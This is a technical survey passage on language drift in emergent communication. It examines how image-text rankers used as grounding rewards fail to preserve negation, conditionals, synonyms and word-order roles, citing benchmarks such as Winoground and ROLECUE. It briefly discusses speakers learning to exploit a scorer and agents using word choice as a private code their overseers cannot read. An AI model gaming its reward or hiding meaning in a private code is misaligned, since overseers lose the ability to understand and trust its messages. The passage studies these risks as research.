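Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did train such models, rewarding both success and brevity. Their speaker, based on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, describes the same four images repeatedly over 20 rounds, and both players have access to the earlier rounds. In each round of the training games, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and a fixed listener model guessed the image from each one. Training then made the speaker favor the shortest successful description over any that was longer or failed. The listener was trained on human captions, and no loss scored the messages against the images directly.

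With human listeners, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while accuracy rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract shapes with no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people responded faster than they did to a model that had not learned to adapt.

Both parts of the reward mattered. Speakers trained on success alone were accurate, but their messages grew 7% longer over a game. When the reward was only for brevity, a model listener performed close to chance.

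The successful speakers shortened their messages mostly by dropping words and reusing the rest. One stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures had them. People similarly shorten "the patio on the eighth floor" to "the patio". The short form has a narrower meaning than usual, but the listener was there when it arose, and the speaker returns to fuller descriptions in the next game. Drift in the speaker's parameters would instead carry over to every new partner.

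Training on task success does not always produce a private language, at least when the listener is fixed and the model starts out with good English. The earlier experiments found the worst drift when the speaker and listener were trained together, which Vaduguru and colleagues did not do. Their human listeners also followed each game from the first round, so the results don't show how well a newcomer would understand the final messages.

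## Meanings that pictures do not fix

A grounding loss preserves only the differences in meaning that change how well a message fits a picture. This is true even when the listener keeps to ordinary English and the speaker has not learned to exploit the scorer.

### A promise about a ball and a hat

Suppose the early negotiation agents, which bargained over books, hats and balls, also had a photograph of the items. If one agent wrote "I will give you the ball if you drop the hat", an image ranker could check only part of the message.

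| Words | What a picture can check | What else could check them |
|---|---|---|
| "ball", "hat" | Whether these objects are on the table | The game's list of items |
| "give", "drop" | A handover in progress, but not a future one. "Drop" here means giving up a claim, while captions use it for falling objects | The final deal |
| "I", "you" | Nothing, unless the ranker receives the writer's identity | The record of who sent the message |
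| "will" | Nothing, because a photograph shows one moment | The state of the game afterwards |
| "if" | Nothing | Several deals, with and without the hat |

The ranker could penalise the speaker for writing "book" instead of "ball". But if the speaker wrote "unless" instead of "if" in a promise, the promise would be reversed and would still fit every photograph as well as before. A word that changes every candidate's score by the same amount has no effect on the grounding loss, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

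Real rankers are not quite this neutral. Captions seldom contain "if", so any effect the word has on a ranker's scores is mostly unrelated to its meaning, but training could still push the speaker towards or away from it. When messages have a maximum length, "if" also takes up space that could describe a visible detail.

In the translation game, adding the ranker helped adjectives more than adverbs. But part of speech is only a rough guide to what a picture can show. "Promise" is a noun, for example, yet its meaning is hard to show in a picture. The ranker also helped with "to", whose meaning no photograph shows.

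Negation is an intermediate case. If the target is an empty sofa and a distractor is a sofa with a dog on it, "a sofa with no dog" identifies the target. But the ranker has to apply "no" to "dog", and many rankers barely do this. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared the vectors that image-text models give to phrases with the sums of the vectors for the separate words. The two were nearly as close as in Word2Vec, an older method that represents words without regard to their order. With a purely additive ranker, the word "dog" would raise the score of the sofa with the dog, so the correct message would favour the distractor.

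Better training may not remove this problem entirely. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) cites theoretical work on models like CLIP, which compare one image vector with one text vector. According to this work, such models cannot preserve objects, their properties, their positions and negation all at once.

### Checking promises against deeds

A language-model prior can keep words like "if" in use, as it did with small grammatical words in the translation game. It is less able to preserve the difference between "if" and "unless", because a promise made with either word is fluent English. The prior would penalize replacing "if" with "unless" somewhat, since "unless" is rarer, but the size of the penalty would not depend on what the agent was going to do.

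A program could compare the promise with the deal that follows. One deal in which the partner gives up the hat is enough to separate "if" from "unless", because a speaker that means "if" then hands over the ball and one that means "unless" keeps it. Separating "if" from "whether or not" requires deals in which the partner keeps the hat. The program needs both kinds of deal, much as a ranker needs contrasting pictures. It could also check "the ball is worth eight points to me", because the game assigns those values even though the other player cannot see them.

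Two groups have already measured word meaning by checking agents' actions. Jacob and colleagues found the shift in "swordman" by comparing the unit named with the unit built, and Toquebiau and colleagues tested direction words by recording where the listener moved. Neither group rewarded agents for passing the check, so using it to prevent drift remains a proposal. Brandizzi reviews many suitable games, in which agents send messages and also navigate, negotiate or try to identify one another's hidden roles. But in most of the recent games, agents send single signals instead of holding a dialogue, so they would make few promises to check.

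The program has to check whether the message matches what the speaker does. Checking only whether the task succeeded would give the same kind of reward that Sullivan and Koller proved puts no limit on drift. A mismatch doesn't prove that a word has changed its meaning, since the speaker may have been bluffing, and a bluff works only if the listener still understands "if" in its usual sense. Researchers could distinguish bluffing from a change in meaning by testing the same speaker in a game where it gains nothing by misleading its partner.

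### Words that fit the same pictures

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a more general difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to know which expression means "same". Quine argued that the linguist could adjust the translation of that expression to suit any of the three readings.

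A ranker trained on English captions rarely has to deal with rabbit stages, but it does meet ordinary words that nearly always fit the same photographs, such as "surfer" and "surfboard". Suppose that 1 photograph in 10,000 shows a board without a surfer, none shows a surfer without a board, and the speaker starts to write "surfboard" when it means the surfer. With 99 random distractors, there is about a 1% chance that one of them shows a board alone. If one does, a perfect ranker's probability for the target falls from 1 to one half, a penalty of 0.69. There is no penalty in other rounds, so the average is about 0.007. A real ranker gets little training in separating the two words and would probably penalise the swap even less.

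Developers could add pictures of lone surfboards to the line-up, but they would have to know in advance which words were at risk of drifting. A language model would catch some cases without that knowledge, such as "a surfboard in a wetsuit".

Agents can also use visual features that have little to do with the objects people name. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a two-picture game in which the sender transmitted one of 100 symbols and neither agent knew any English. The two pictures always showed different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, drawn from 463 kinds. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a pretrained image network. In one version, both agents received the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver got photographs of a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should have encouraged the agents to use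 symbols for kinds of object.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each version. For each agent, they measured the similarity between its internal representations of every two test photographs, then correlated these similarities with those of its partner and of the image network. In the 96 successful runs with shared photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between the partners but 0.33 between either agent and the image network. In one run, photographs of two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image network and −0.27 in the sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the image network and 0.94 in the sender.

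On average, the agents' representations of photographs of the same kind of object became less alike. This counts against the harmless explanation that the agents stopped distinguishing one avocado from another because the game never required it, since that should have made the representations more alike.

The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table gives success rates, where guessing would score 50%.

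| Training | Tested on shared photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of the noise pairs when the other input became the target. This suggests that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this feature", and that the agents could apply that rule to inputs that contained no objects.

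Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had extracted no information about kinds of object. The noise test shows that the agents could succeed without such information, but the 83% on different photographs suggests that they had some. The receiver never saw the sender's photograph of a beaver, so the message must have conveyed something that beavers share, even if only a typical colour or texture. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that studies of this sort usually rely on a fixed, pretrained image network. Such studies therefore show how a code relates to that network's output, not how communicating would change what the agents perceive. Learning from raw pixels is not an easy alternative. Brandizzi describes an experiment in which agents trained this way overfitted their dataset and developed an unstable code.

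Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest keeping the agents' representations closer to their visual input, but they did not test this. A ranker trained on human captions addresses part of the problem, because it gives "beaver" a low score for a bayonet no matter how the two pictures compare on some hidden feature. Agents can still use the choice between true descriptions as a private code, as the speaker that chose captions about hats may have done.

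### Who bites whom

The sentences "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" contain the same words. If a ranker represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, its score for image *i* is

s(i, m) = u_i · Σ_t w_t

where u_i is the image's vector and w_t is the vector of word *t*. The order of the words makes no difference to the sum, so every picture gets the same score from both sentences. The grounding loss is then also the same, even if the distractor shows exactly the reverse event. A speaker and listener could exchange the roles of biter and bitten without any penalty from the ranker.

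A language model without the picture would assign a higher probability to "the dog bites the man" than to the reverse, because that is the more common event. This would work against a general swap of the two roles, but it would also penalise the correct sentence for a photograph of a man biting a dog. It would assign similar probabilities to "the girl pushes the boy" and its reverse.

Real rankers are not perfectly additive, so the question is whether they are sensitive enough to word order. Call the two scenes A and B, and their correct captions *a* and *b*. If A is the target and B is the only distractor, the softmax reward depends on the difference between the two pictures' scores. It favours the correct caption when

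s(A, a) − s(B, a) > s(A, b) − s(B, b)

or equivalently when

s(A, a) + s(B, b) > s(A, b) + s(B, a)

The two correct pairings must therefore have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. If the distractors are unrelated pictures whose scores barely change with word order, *a* only has to score higher than *b* for picture A.

The standard test, *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), is stricter. It has 400 sets of two pictures and two captions, and the two captions in each set use the same words in a different order. The table gives the share of sets each model got right.

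| | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | All four choices right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL, best of the models on all four | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VSE++ trained on Flickr30k | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows a ranker with the same design as the one in the translation game. Models can score below chance if they prefer one picture whichever caption they receive. Some failures do not concern word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the sets required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

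In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested roles and positions on a larger scale, with about 24,000 pairs of captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, another image-text model, gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

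Researchers traced image-text models' weakness with word order to training. When they shuffled the words in every caption of two standard datasets, most models became only slightly worse at finding the right picture. These models learn by matching captions to pictures, and their training data contain few pictures whose captions differ only in word order, so they can do well while largely ignoring that order.

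### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the strict Winoground measure understates what models can do. Their alternative compares the total score of the correct pairings with that of the wrong ones. The same condition applies to a softmax reward whose only distractor is the reverse scene.

| Model | All four choices right | Correct pairings have the higher total |
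|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50% |
| SigLIP-B16, a small model similar to CLIP | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |

A reward from SigLIP would thus favour the correct caption in about two-thirds of Winoground sets, provided the developers supplied the reverse scene. This might be enough to protect word order on average, but the meaning of a verb that SigLIP consistently scores wrongly could still drift.

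Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4.1, at 91.4%, surpasses human performance of 85.5%. The comparison is unequal, because the human figure comes from the stricter measure and the human raters judged one picture and one caption at a time.

Models that encode pictures and text separately do worse when the pictures are nearly identical. Delisle and Perona edited 80 generated scenes to make 1,776 pairs in which only 8% of the pixels changed on average, compared with 97% in earlier tests. All 22 models they tested scored at or below chance. Only 45 pairs swap who does what to whom, while the others change properties such as colour, number or position. The test uses the strict measure, so a model could fail it even when the correct pairings had the higher total.

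Models that process the picture and sentence together can do much better. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, generated 192 pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, one acting on the other, for example by pushing or feeding. Eight open models judged whether sentences in six languages described the roles correctly. The table covers the half of the sentences that mention the person acted upon first, as in "Blue is pushed by red". Guessing would score 50%. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 exclude pictures of chasing.

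| Model | Identifies who acts in the picture | Judges sentences with the person acted upon first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.5% | Nearly perfect |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | At least 90% in every language |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.0% | 65.1% in Turkish |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 99.4% | 18.8% in German |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 6.8% in German, 6.0% in Turkish |

A score near 6% means that the model nearly always reverses the roles, probably by treating the first person mentioned as the one acting. Using such a model as the reward would encourage the speaker to swap the roles in these sentences. The two strongest models would be far safer scorers, at least for simple scenes with two clearly marked people.

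### Making scorers sensitive to roles

Hard distractors cannot help a purely additive ranker, because it gives the reverse scene the same score for both sentences. The ranker first has to learn to tell the sentences apart. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with hard distractors, using captions with swapped nouns or other phrases and pictures similar to the correct one. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on their test of roles and positions, and from 46% to 86% on choosing the correctly ordered caption among five on COCO.

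Some of the swapped captions were absurd, such as a horse drinking grass, so the model could have learned to reject those without using the picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also did not use the improved model to reward a speaker. *Re3Cap*, a 2026 paper by Jia, Dong and colleagues, attributes the exploitation of CLIP-based caption rewards to the models' limited ability to represent how words combine.

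Changing the text encoder is another option. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LIFT, which keeps a pretrained language model fixed as the text encoder and trains only the image encoder to match it. The book reports that LIFT handles properties and relations better, and attributes this to the richer text vectors. *BEiTScore* (2026) presents a caption scorer small enough to run with little compute, and reports better Winoground results than earlier encoders and some scorers based on large language models.

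Other methods change how an existing model compares the picture with the text. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) matched parts of the image with parts of the caption. This raised the share of pairs that CLIP got completely right from 2.0% to 75.6% for pairs that differed in colour, but only from 0.4% to 7.2% for pairs that differed in size, perhaps because size depends on comparing objects. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) removed the content that the two captions share. The model could then match "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people" to their pictures, but it still failed on another pair, in which a dog and a person exchange places. The successful case suggests that the model had kept some information about roles, but that the shared content had obscured it.

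For roles, Abtahi and Maksud tested a more explicit check. They asked a model who acts in the picture, separately asked it who acts according to the sentence, and compared the two answers outside the model. In some settings, the model answered both questions reliably but did far worse, by up to 44.9 percentage points, when asked to judge the picture and sentence together directly. Asking it to do both steps in one prompt did not reliably help and often made it less accurate. Developers could use this check as a reward, but the experiment tested only its accuracy on fixed sentences.

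Some roles are also hard to identify in a still picture. InternVL3.5-8B correctly identified the chaser in only 6.2% of the chasing scenes, although it was almost perfect on the other actions. *LaViSA* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a model mistook a cat for the animal being chased because it was a step ahead of a lion, when both were chasing a chicken. Video could show who changes direction in response to whom, and it could distinguish "will give" from "gave" by showing the handover. Lee and colleagues and Lazaridou and colleagues used only still pictures, so their experiments do not show whether video would reduce drift. Even a complete recording of the negotiation would not show what the speaker would have done if its partner had kept the hat.
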